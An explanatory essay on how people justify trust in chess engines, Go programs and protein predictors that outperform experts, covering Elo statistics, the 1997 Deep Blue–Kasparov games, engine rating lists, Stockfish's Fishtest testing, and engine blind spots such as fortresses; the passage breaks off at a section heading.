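# Trusting chess engines, Go programs and protein structure predictors that outperform experts

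## How a system can be judged by people it outperforms

A superhuman narrow system is a program that does one well-defined task better than the best human experts and does nothing else. The best-known examples play board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the leading Go professionals two decades later. Programs like these, which choose moves and evaluate positions, are called engines. Outside games, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

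A grandmaster who disagrees with a modern chess engine about a move is probably wrong, so he can't check the engine by asking whether he would have played the move himself, and he needs some other reason to believe it. Users of Go programs and protein structure predictors have the same problem.

A person can have two kinds of reason to trust a system that outperforms them. The first is knowledge of how it works, as when an engineer trusts a bridge because she can calculate what load the girders will bear. The second is a record of good results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it acts in the body, because it lowered patients' fevers. Outcome validation means judging a system by how its outputs turn out, without knowing why it produces them. Most of people's trust in superhuman narrow systems is based on it.

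### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

People can have justified beliefs about a player whose moves are beyond them. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines Kasparov facing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find himself, so he would give the same answer for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore does not change his forecast of any single move, but it does change his forecast of the result. He puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a win for Mr. G would be evidence against his belief.

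He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing where the friend wants to go and believing the friend can get there.

In chess the aim is obvious, so trust depends entirely on belief in the player's ability. That belief can come from outcome validation, even when the player is human. A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay argued that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but that his record of beating ordinary masters is enough to predict that he will beat them again.

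The name for this state of mind is Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much cleverer than himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as growing less confident about a program's exact actions while growing more confident about where they will lead. The first half follows from a short argument. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue, simply by making the moves he predicted. A programmer who builds a player stronger than himself therefore gives up the ability to foresee its moves, at least, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds, "without machine aid". (A second copy of the engine would predict them perfectly well.)

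A thought experiment in the same reference work separates this uncertainty from plain ignorance. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its human opponent assigns a probability to every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The human's forecasts for the two players are identical on every turn, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move he thought unlikely, the move is probably bad, but if Deep Blue does, he concludes that the move is better than any he had found and becomes more pessimistic about his game.

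The conclusion about Deep Blue is only as justified as the belief that Deep Blue is strong in the position on the board. In a position it handles badly, a weaker player would struggle to tell a blunder from a deep idea, since he expected neither.

### How the programs choose their moves

Deep Blue's programmers relied on more than its record. They knew that it searched possible continuations for those that favoured it, and Arbital describes this as a well-justified, if abstract, reason to believe that it would play to win. How useful such knowledge is depends on the system's design, and there are two main designs.

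The older design combines search with a hand-written evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this design as it stood in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop in the open. Programmers list features of a position, such as the material on each side, the safety of the kings and the structure of the pawns, and give each feature a weight. The engine multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score. The score is reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine plays out any pending captures before scoring.

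The engine looks ahead using minimax search. It tries each of its moves, each reply, each answer to the reply and so on, and scores the positions at the end of these lines. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks whatever is best for itself. This would be far too slow without a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the engine has established that move A leaves it slightly ahead. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines wins a knight for the opponent. It can drop B at once, because that reply already makes B worse than A, whatever the other replies are. This shortcut never changes the result of the search. Stockfish also used riskier shortcuts, which skip lines that merely look unpromising.

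Silver and colleagues' program, AlphaZero, replaces the hand-written formula with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose millions of numerical parameters come from training. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, as a first guess at which moves deserve attention, and a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. Programmers call a network that suggests moves a policy network and one that estimates the result a value network. AlphaZero uses one network for both purposes.

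AlphaZero also searches, using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good value estimates so far, and that it has seldom tried. It then plays a move that the simulations chose often. The number of positions such a program examines before a move is called its number of visits, and more visits generally mean stronger play. Because the network guides the search, AlphaZero could manage with about 80,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

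The parameters come from self-play. The network starts with random ones, and the program plays both sides of a game, using the search to pick every move. When the game ends, the rules give its result, *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity:

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network's estimate *v* was 0.8 and the player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.8)², or 3.24; if the estimate was −0.8, the penalty is 0.04. The second term pulls the network's initial move probabilities, **p**, towards those the search produced by looking ahead, **π**. The third keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats without using any human games.

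The two designs have since converged. Stockfish's developers first added a small neural network alongside their hand-written evaluation, then deleted the hand-written part in version 16.1. The engine still relies on speed, searching more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the notes to Stockfish 18.

The change matters a good deal for trust because a programmer could read the old formula term by term and object that it undervalued, say, a trapped bishop, while nobody can read a network's parameters that way. The builders still know the rules, the search procedure and the aim of the training, so they have the same abstract kind of knowledge that Deep Blue's programmers had. But they have to find out from results how well the network evaluates a given type of position.

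### What settles whether an output was right

Experts cannot judge the results of a system that outperforms them, so the results must be checked against ground truth, an independent source that establishes whether an output was right. Two kinds of ground truth matter for these systems.

The rules of a game provide an easy way to check whether a program wins, even if it outperforms every expert. They show instantly and without error who won, so self-play can generate millions of games and score them all. But they don't show whether a single move was good. If an engine wins in sixty moves, move 23 may still have been a mistake that the opponent missed.

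Researchers judge predicted protein structures against laboratory measurements. Experimenters work out where a protein's atoms lie, for instance from the pattern in which a crystal of it scatters X-rays, and anyone can then compare the predicted structure with the measured one. This comparison gives much more detail than the result of a game, because it can show that one part of a prediction is right and another wrong. But measurement is slow and expensive, has errors of its own, and has been done for only some proteins. Organisers can still test predictions fairly by collecting them before the measurements are public, as they do in CASP, a contest held every two years.

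### Turning results into a number

Players of games usually sum up a record as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player rated 2500 against one rated 2300. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5; ten to that power is about 0.316; and 1/1.316 is 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. After each game the ratings move by a constant times the gap between the actual and the expected score. With the constant of 10 that applies to established top players, the favourite gains 2.4 points for winning this game and drops 7.6 for losing it.

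Statisticians have checked the formula's predictions against game results. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used more than 7.6 million tournament games. When a 2500 player had the white pieces against a 2300 player, White won 69.3% of the time, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, for an average score of 0.78. The formula predicts 0.76, and a slightly higher score is expected because it ignores White's advantage of moving first. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, put that advantage at about 35 rating points among strong human players and 39 among engines. However, ratings have to be adjusted to keep the predictions accurate. Human results had drifted so far from the official tables that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) compressed its ratings in March 2024 to bring the two back together.

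The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings alone. Adding 500 points to every rating in a pool of players would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scale, which FIDE (2023) calls arbitrary, has no natural zero. The engines in Berg's data had ratings of up to 3,496, earned against other engines. The human champion Magnus Carlsen peaked at 2,882, playing mostly against humans. Unless enough games connect the two pools, subtracting one rating from the other gives at best a rough guess at the difference in strength.

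A single number per player also cannot represent a cycle in which A regularly beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Human players know that the result depends partly on who the opponent is. Berg remarks that they study each other's favourite openings before a game, and that this can dramatically influence the result.

### What a clean record does and doesn't bound

An Elo rating measures average-case strength, or how well a system does in the situations it usually meets. Worst-case reliability is how well it does in the situations that are hardest for it, including those an opponent seeks out. A program can have a very high rating and still be unreliable in some positions. Stockfish 16.1 outplayed every earlier version of the engine, gaining up to 27 Elo points on its predecessor. It also introduced a second, smaller network to evaluate lopsided positions quickly. The developers have since removed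 that network, and the notes to Stockfish 19 report better play in positions where it had underperformed.

A system that has never failed could still fail, but the number of trials can be used to estimate an upper limit on that probability. Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that they use the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, and *n* is above 30, then with 95% confidence its probability is at most 3/*n*.

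The derivation takes a few lines. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Find the *p* for which this chance is just 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 1,000 trials and no failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a run without failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

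The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a report finds zero harms. Unlike a lost game of chess, a wrong prediction about a protein that nobody has measured is very easy to overlook.

It also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same source as the cases the system will meet later. A thousand games that share the same twenty opening moves provide far less evidence than a thousand independent games. An opponent who looks for failures presents cases from a completely different source.

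A Go program might collapse in one rare type of position that arises in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. If testers play 1,000 ordinary games against it, the chance that they see no collapse is 0.99999 to the power 1,000, or 99%. They would then use the rule of three to report, correctly, a failure rate below 0.3%. But an opponent who worked out how to steer games into the bad position would beat the program every time. Those losses would not contradict the rule of three, which applies only to the kind of games the testers played.

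Finding the position need not take insight, either. By the same formula, used in reverse, someone who plays 300,000 ordinary games against a private copy of the program has a 95% chance of hitting the collapse at least once. If the program always answers the same moves in the same way, he can then replay that game as often as he likes. A search that learns from near misses should find it sooner.

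Testers would learn little from more ordinary games about how a program would do against an opponent who is trying to find its weaknesses. For some games, mathematicians can calculate the most any opponent could gain against a player with a fixed strategy. This figure, called the player's exploitability, measures the worst case. Nobody can calculate it for full-sized chess or Go, so evidence about the worst case has to come from people who tried hard to make the program lose.

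## Deep Blue against Kasparov in 1997: a bug and a strong move, both misread

In February 1996 Kasparov lost the first game of a match against an earlier version of Deep Blue, then found its weaknesses and won 4–2. Deep Blue won the six-game rematch, held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, by 3½–2½. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points.

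Kasparov later wrote that he had prepared by following the conventional wisdom about computers. He planned to avoid early fights, manoeuvre slowly and wait for a positional mistake, a move that loses nothing at once but leaves a lasting weakness. Chess programs of the 1990s calculated captures and threats far better than they judged such weaknesses, and they had a reputation for grabbing pieces and pawns. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs.

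The 1997 machine was a good deal better than the 1996 one. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the builders' technical account, describes 480 purpose-built chess chips that together examined an average of 126 million positions a second in searches lasting over a minute. The builders had spent most of the time since 1996 on the evaluation of positions, which now drew on about 8,000 features. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine day after day and reported any move that looked wrong to him.

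### Game 1: a random move

Kasparov's plan worked in game 1. By the 44th move Deep Blue, playing Black, was clearly losing, though a check with its rook would have prolonged the game. Instead it moved the rook to d1 (44...Rd1 in chess notation, where the dots mark a move by Black). Kasparov replied by pushing a pawn and won.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had produced the move, and Silver published the story in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. Finley (2012) reported it in *Wired*, writing that the machine could not select a move and picked one at random. Campbell gave Foo (2014) a slightly different account on the radio, in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the machine was calculating a move that would prolong the game and "at the last second" switched to a completely different one.

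Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, supports the second version in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. Chess programmers quoted the passage while arguing with Hyatt online in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*. Hsu wrote that the machine was going to move its rook to f5, but a bug made it move the rook to d1. The same bug, which involved how the program managed its thinking time, had already made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. Joe Hoane, the third builder, fixed it the night after game 1. The 2001 paper explains the program's time management in some detail but does not mention the bug.

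If Deep Blue couldn't select a move, it had reached the limit of its ability at chess. In Hsu's account, it had found a sensible move but failed to play it. Hsu's account is more likely, because it fits both what Campbell said on the radio and the earlier incident. The smaller machine still beat Christiansen 1½–½, so nobody could have guessed from the result that it had a serious fault.

It is much less certain that the bug affected Kasparov. Silver argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of "superior intelligence". The move could have made sense if the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that every alternative also lost, because it might as well then end the game quickly. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He theorized that Kasparov went into the second game overestimating the machine, but told Foo he could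 not confirm this.

Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov found the idea ridiculous and that the move had no impact on his later play. Hyatt, a chess programmer, called the story idle speculation. The phrase about superior intelligence isn't Kasparov's. Finley attributes it to Campbell, while Boyd's radio essay and *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, attribute it to Silver.

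Kasparov's behaviour doesn't fit the theory well. He was exuberant after game 1, and in game 2 he again steered for the kind of position computers were supposed to play badly. His public complaint was about a move from game 2. Still, the misreading was easy to make. According to another participant in the online argument, Hyatt himself had first suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move the machine could see. He accepted that there was a bug only after someone quoted Hsu's book.

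### Game 2: a move too good for a machine

In game 2 Deep Blue played White and slowly forced Kasparov into a passive position. At move 36 it could have sent its queen to b6 to attack his pawns. *Deep Blue's cheating move*, by the chess writer Albert Silver (2015), reprints notes by the grandmaster John Nunn that explain why this was a trap. While White spent time winning two pawns, Black could push a pawn from e5 to e4, freeing the bishop stuck behind it and gaining real counterplay. Nunn wrote that most programs of the day took the material.

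Deep Blue instead exchanged one pair of pawns (36.axb5 axb5) and then put its bishop on e4 (37.Be4), right in front of the pawn that Black needed to advance. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan later called this "an incredibly refined move". Kasparov wrote some weeks after the game that the machine had turned down a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger".

Kasparov resigned after White's 45th move. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have moved his queen to e3 and forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. (The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn".) Deep Blue had allowed this one move earlier by moving its king to the wrong square. Kasparov's team waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine. He thought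 for five minutes and conceded that he had missed the draw. He later said he had never resigned a drawn position before.

At the end of game 2, Kasparov trusted Deep Blue's calculation too much. According to Greengard, he did not look for the draw because he assumed the machine would never have allowed one. He gave the computer "the benefit of the doubt", whereas against a human he would have tried for the draw in the hope of a miscalculation.

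Two days later, after drawing game 3, Kasparov suggested to the audience that humans might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves. He said he knew how computers played chess. He argued that only the best players in the world could find 37.Be4, and that a machine strong enough to find it would not have missed an easy draw a few moves later.

### How the search found the move

Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation obvious to anyone who wrote chess programs. Deep Blue's search was deep enough to show why 37.Be4 was good, but the perpetual check lay slightly beyond its range. Kasparov judged how hard each was to find by how hard it would be for a grandmaster, but for Deep Blue the difficulty depended on how many moves ahead it had to search.

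The machine's log of its thinking, which Hyatt reproduced, shows the decision step by step. A program like Deep Blue searches to a certain depth, then starts again one step deeper, and revises its choice as it goes. At move 37 sending the queen to b6 was still possible, and this was the move Deep Blue preferred at first:

| Search depth | Time | Preferred move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 seconds | Queen to b6 | 53 |
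| 10 | 33 seconds | Queen to b6 | 55 |
| 11 | 182 seconds | Bishop to e4 | 37 |

At depth 11 the score for the queen move fell from 55 to 32, below the bishop move's 37, so Deep Blue switched to the bishop move. It played the move after 199 seconds according to the log, not the roughly 15 minutes that Schaeffer and Plaat give. If the search had stopped one level earlier, Deep Blue would have moved the queen to b6, as Kasparov expected of a computer.

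The machine searched further than its nominal depth suggests, because it followed forcing lines much further than quiet ones. Campbell and colleagues reran this position on the smaller machine and estimated that at depth 11 its longest lines reached 26 to 36 moves, counting each side's moves separately. A choice that seemed to show a human sense of danger could therefore come from calculation.

Some of it did come from humans, who had built their knowledge into the machine before the match. Programs normally put little value on a rook standing behind a pawn of its own color. Deep Blue's builders gave such a rook about half the value of an open line if the pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn, since the line might open at any time. They call this feature critically important in game 2, where the machine lined up both rooks behind such a pawn and did not capture with it until move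 36.

Other programs have since chosen the same moves. Hyatt gave the position at move 37 to Crafty, another engine, on old hardware. It ranked the queen move first for about six seconds, then found a problem with it and switched to the bishop move. For move 36, Albert Silver found that three leading engines of 2015 all chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. Analysis with one of them, Komodo 8, also showed that the trap was less dangerous than Nunn had thought. Moving the queen to b6 at once would have kept a strong advantage, provided that White followed it with the bishop move instead of just taking pawns.

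### What the logs settled

Kasparov asked IBM for the printed logs of Deep Blue's calculations. In an article for *Time* later in May 1997, he complained that he still had not received all of them. IBM eventually put the logs on its website. In a comment under Albert Silver's article, Benjamin said that he had received copies in 1997 and that IBM had not thought it important to publish them. Another commenter quoted Benjamin as saying that, according to the logs, Deep Blue rated every move best just before playing it.

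That reader was not satisfied. He argued that IBM could have edited the logs, and that only a demonstration on the original machine, which IBM had dismantled, would have proved anything. He was right that a company's own records are weak evidence when the company stands accused. Schaeffer and Plaat also pointed out that IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the match sponsor, so it paid all the supposedly neutral officials, though they added that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. But a demonstration might not have settled the matter. Deep Blue's search ran on many processors at once, and small differences in timing could change its course, so the machine did not always produce the same result from the same position.

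The better evidence comes from the other engines, because it doesn't depend on IBM's honesty. Kasparov suspected human intervention on the grounds that no computer could have found 37.Be4, but ordinary programs find it by searching. This doesn't prove that no human intervened in 1997, but it removes the grounds for his suspicion.

### Two opposite mistakes

If Silver's story is right, a bug made Deep Blue play one move in game 1 as the imaginary RandomBlue would, and Kasparov mistook it for a deep idea. In game 2, he suspected that a human had intervened when Deep Blue played a move it had found by ordinary search. Both times, he would have been judging the machine by a single move he could not explain.

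Deep Blue's builders were not much better than Kasparov at telling a bug from a good move by eye. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell recalled many occasions when a move upset the team and they assumed it was a bug. After a long investigation, they would find that every other move lost or made the position much worse. As the programs improved, a strange move was almost always a good one. Campbell also said the code could contain "the most horrendous errors you can imagine" and the program would still play reasonable chess, because the search made up for them. The builders could check the logs to find out whether a move was a bug or a good move, while Kasparov had to guess during the game.

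Kasparov may also have lost game 6 because he guessed wrong about the machine. On his seventh move he moved a pawn to h6, which let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight for a powerful attack, and he resigned after only 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat believed he had mixed up the order of two moves. Kasparov said much later that he had known about the sacrifice and had relied on the machine to avoid it, since computers did not give up a piece unless their search found a concrete gain. But the sacrifice was in Deep Blue's opening book, a list of prepared moves that it could play without searching.

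### What six games could prove

Schaeffer and Plaat did not conclude that Deep Blue was the stronger player. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances, including at least one win that he missed in game 4. A grandmaster whose recollections Chess Tigers published was "absolutely convinced" that Kasparov was still much stronger in 1997. The score can't refute them. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, an average of 3.5/6, or 0.583 points a game. The spread of the individual results around that average gives a rough idea of how far luck could have moved it:

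Variance = (2 × 1² + 3 × 0.5² + 1 × 0²)/6 − 0.583² ≈ 0.118

Standard error = √(0.118/6) ≈ 0.14

95% range = 0.583 ± 1.96 × 0.14, or about 0.31 to 0.86

Deep Blue's true expected score against Kasparov could have been anywhere from 31% to 86%. That is equivalent to being anywhere from about 140 Elo points weaker than him to about 310 points stronger. The formula behind this range works poorly for so few games, and the usual correction for small samples widens the range to between 19% and 98%. The games were also not independent trials, because IBM's team adjusted the program between games and Kasparov said he never regained his usual concentration after game 2.

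At the same scoring rate, Deep Blue would have needed about 66 games, or eleven such matches, for the rough 95% range around that rate to be entirely above one half. Kasparov challenged IBM to play ten more games that autumn. IBM declined and retired the machine.

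## How chess players came to accept engines as judges

Matches against commercial programs soon settled the question that Deep Blue's six games had left open. Three matches between leading players and these programs were drawn in 2002 and 2003, but programs on ordinary desktop computers won clearly in 2005 and 2006. The 2006 win, over the reigning world champion Vladimir Kramnik, came in the last major match between a leading player and a program. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, could play as well as the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time.

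Players lost interest in competing against such strong engines and began to use them as judges. They run an engine over a finished game, and if the score drops sharply after a move, they call the move a blunder. Researchers also use engines this way. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, a 2020 paper, used Stockfish's scores to measure the mistakes people make on Lichess, a free chess site. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) used Stockfish 16 as an "oracle" to train a neural network, giving the engine 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move.

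An engine used as a judge has to be right about the position on the board. Most of the evidence for engines concerns how well they play, and a player can win a match despite misjudging some positions.

### Rating lists and a championship

Volunteers measure engines by playing them against each other. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays slow games, with two hours for the first 40 moves, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019). The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) group plays faster games, and far more of them. CCRL (2026) computed its 16 May blitz ratings from 1,961,809 games among 2,782 programs, and 45.9% of the games were draws. Stockfish 17.1 came first with a rating of 3792, plus or minus 10 points.

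The best-known contest is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose two strongest entrants meet in a 100-game "superfinal". Chessdom reported in *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* that a development version of Stockfish beat Reckless, a relative newcomer, by 59 points to 41 in the match that ended in April 2026. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23, which corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points.

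In the 2018–19 superfinal, 81 of the 100 games were drawn. Top engines draw so many games from balanced positions that the organisers make them start from openings that favour one side, and each engine plays each opening once with each colour. Chessdom's *Computer chess* calls such risky lines necessary for decisive games. Draw rates therefore depend on the openings as well as the engines, so a lower rate does not mean that the engines are making more mistakes. Of the 27,000 fast games reported in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, 62.1% were draws, White won 31.6% and Black won 6.3%.

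Which engine ranks first also depends on the conditions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, put Reckless 0.9.0 eight points ahead of Stockfish 18 at Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, but that lead is too small to be meaningful because each rating has a margin of error of eight or nine points. A version of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that re-creates AlphaZero's method, led the *Diary STC rating list* in January 2026. Stockfish 19, released in September, gained up to 44 points on version 18 in its developers' own tests, and CCRL's testers had only just begun testing it.

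### Why an engine's rating is not a human rating

In 2026 Stockfish 18 was rated 3612 on another testing group's list (Schüle, 2026, *CEGT*) and 3804 on the fast-game list. On CCRL's lists for two variants with shuffled pieces, it was rated 3829 in Chess324 and 4093 in Fischer Random. The games differed in speed and starting position, but the 481-point spread doesn't measure a difference in strength, because Elo ratings have no natural zero and each list's testers can choose where to set the numbers.

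SSDF tied its scale to human players in 2000, using games between engines and people. Since then engines have gained hundreds of points, almost entirely in games against other engines. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026), another rating list, calls its unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because its author thinks engines no longer have realistic ratings on the human scale. He instead fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905.

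Chess programmers have tried to convert one scale into the other. A participant in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a forum debate, offered this rule of thumb:

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

The conversion would lower Stockfish 17.1's rating from 3792 to 3494. But the same person said extrapolating beyond the range of the data was useless, and no human is anywhere near that strong. Another participant pointed out that people can exploit a computer's weaknesses, and that nobody knew how much this helped them.

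The lists differ in scale as well as in starting point, so subtracting a constant would not be enough either. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman noted that CCRL's main list and the CEGT list roughly agreed around 3500, but that CCRL's ratings were about 200 to 250 points higher for engines about as strong as good amateurs. He attributed the difference to the two programs that the groups use to turn results into ratings.

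### How a change gets into Stockfish

Stockfish's developers also rely on game results when they build the engine. Volunteers submit changes, such as a new rule for skipping unpromising lines or a newly trained network, to a testing system called Fishtest. Other volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one. Fishtest's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to start with a short time control and then use a long one. A typical short game gives each side about ten seconds, plus a tenth of a second per move.

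Most changes help by a point or two at best, so a test may need tens of thousands of games. Fishtest doesn't fix the number in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as the results come in, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains two points. The test calculates how likely the results so far would be under each hypothesis, divides the second likelihood by the first and takes the logarithm. If the developers accept a 5% risk of passing a worthless change and a 5% risk of rejecting a good one, the test stops when this log-likelihood ratio reaches either of two bounds:

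ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94

A change passes at the upper bound, where the results are 19 times as likely if it helps as if it doesn't, and fails at the lower bound, where that ratio is reversed.

A test from August 2026, whose results Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) lists, shows how small the effects are. The changed version played 139,242 games, winning 36,650, losing 36,248 and drawing the rest. Its average score was 0.50144, equivalent to a gain of one ordinary Elo point. Fishtest sets its hypotheses in "normalized" Elo, which divides the advantage by the spread of the results:

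*t* = (average score − ½) / standard deviation per game = 0.00144/0.220 ≈ 0.00656

The hypothesis of two normalized points corresponds to *t*₁ = 0.00576. For *n* games, a standard approximation then gives:

log-likelihood ratio ≈ *n* · *t*₁ · (*t* − *t*₁/2) = 139,242 × 0.00576 × (0.00656 − 0.00288) ≈ 2.95

That is just over the bound, so the change passed.

Fishtest calculates this standard deviation from pairs of games. The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours, and Fishtest records the pair's combined result. A lopsided opening that White wins both times then counts as a tie instead of as a win and a loss. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* says that this saves a great deal of testing. In the August test, treating the games as unrelated would have given 2.7 times the variance, so the developers would have needed roughly 2.7 times as many games. Fishtest also runs a statistical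 check to catch volunteers' computers that return abnormal results.

Contributors to Stockfish usually have a reason to expect that a change will help, but the developers judge it by its results in test games. In February 2026, according to Stockfish (2026), a new network design with one layer doubled in size failed the short test after 189,184 games. It then passed the long test after 37,902 games, and the developers adopted it. They had argued that the larger layer was now worth the extra computing time, but nobody had to show which positions it evaluated better.

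Developers can also remove parts of an engine if the change passes the same kind of test. In 2017, in *Please explain Stockfish Dev Data*, TheTreeSurgeon asked other players to decode a message recording the removal of a limit from the scoring of king safety. For this kind of change, the developers set the hypotheses lower, at a loss of three points and a gain of one, because they only want to know that the engine hasn't become noticeably worse. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, notes that passing the test doesn't establish the exact size of the difference.

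Out of 1,000 changes that do nothing, about 50 would pass one test by luck, and two or three would pass both and get through. That matters little for playing strength, since the developers also measure the engine's overall progress from time to time. A bigger limitation for Stockfish as a judge is that Fishtest pits versions of Stockfish against each other. If both versions misjudge the same kind of position, neither can exploit the other's mistake, and the score doesn't change.

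### Positions with a known answer

Programmers have worked out the exact result, under perfect play, of every chess position with very few pieces. They start from every possible checkmate and work backwards, move by move, and store the results in a database called a tablebase.

Unlike game results, a tablebase can grade individual moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) applied one to positions from a large collection of human games, counting a move as an error only if it worsened the player's result under perfect play, for instance by turning a win into a draw. Amateurs often erred in these simple-looking positions, and even the world's best players erred at a nontrivial rate.

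The same method works for engines if testers first remove the access to tablebases that engines ordinarily have. CCRL's blitz conditions allow tablebases of up to six pieces, and the TCEC organisers stop games once a tablebase gives the result. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) found that 34% of the games in that match ended this way. An analyst with a tablebase doesn't have to trust the engine's judgment of the endgames it covers. No tablebase covers positions with twenty pieces, and an engine's accuracy in simple endgames is weak evidence of its accuracy there.

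### Fortresses and hidden mates

Chess players call a position a fortress if the side with fewer pieces can hold out forever. Suppose White has a king, a pawn on the h-file and a bishop that moves on light squares, while Black has only a king, on h8. White is ahead by about four pawns' worth of material, but the pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square that the bishop can never attack. Black can keep moving his king out of the corner and back. If White takes away every square next to the corner, Black has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

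An engine with a tablebase gets this example right immediately. Larger fortresses are harder, because the side with more material can shuffle its pieces for fifty moves without losing anything. A search that looks 30 moves ahead finds the same material advantage at the end of every line. Its score may therefore stay high however long it runs, even though a human can see that no plan makes progress.

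Even the strongest engines have mistaken fortresses for wins in recent matches. Two games of the TCEC superfinal that ended in January 2025 reached a fortress in which a rook held out against a queen. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (My TCEC Experience, 2025) reports that Stockfish's score showed a win for a while in one of them. The notes to Stockfish 18, released a year later, claim that it evaluates fortresses and detects stalemates significantly better than earlier versions, but they give no error rate.

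Engines can also miss a win. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a composed puzzle in which White, far behind in material, can force checkmate, starting with a check on f6. After examining 60 million positions, Leela still gave White only a 4.9% chance of winning with that move. Its policy network had assigned the check a probability of 7.4%, against 15.8% for a capture on e3, so the search devoted 92.5% of its effort to the capture and 7.4% to the check. White's third move in the solution gives up a bishop, which looks like a blunder until the search has found the whole route to mate. Because the line looked bad, the search didn't explore it enough to find the mate.

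The puzzle was composed to be difficult, and the result applies to Leela as it was in 2021. But it shows that a program can search millions of positions and still overlook the right one. *Impartial Games* (2022) found other positions in which Leela had trouble finding the winning move because the outcome depended on parity (whether a count was odd or even).

### Catching an engine in a contradiction

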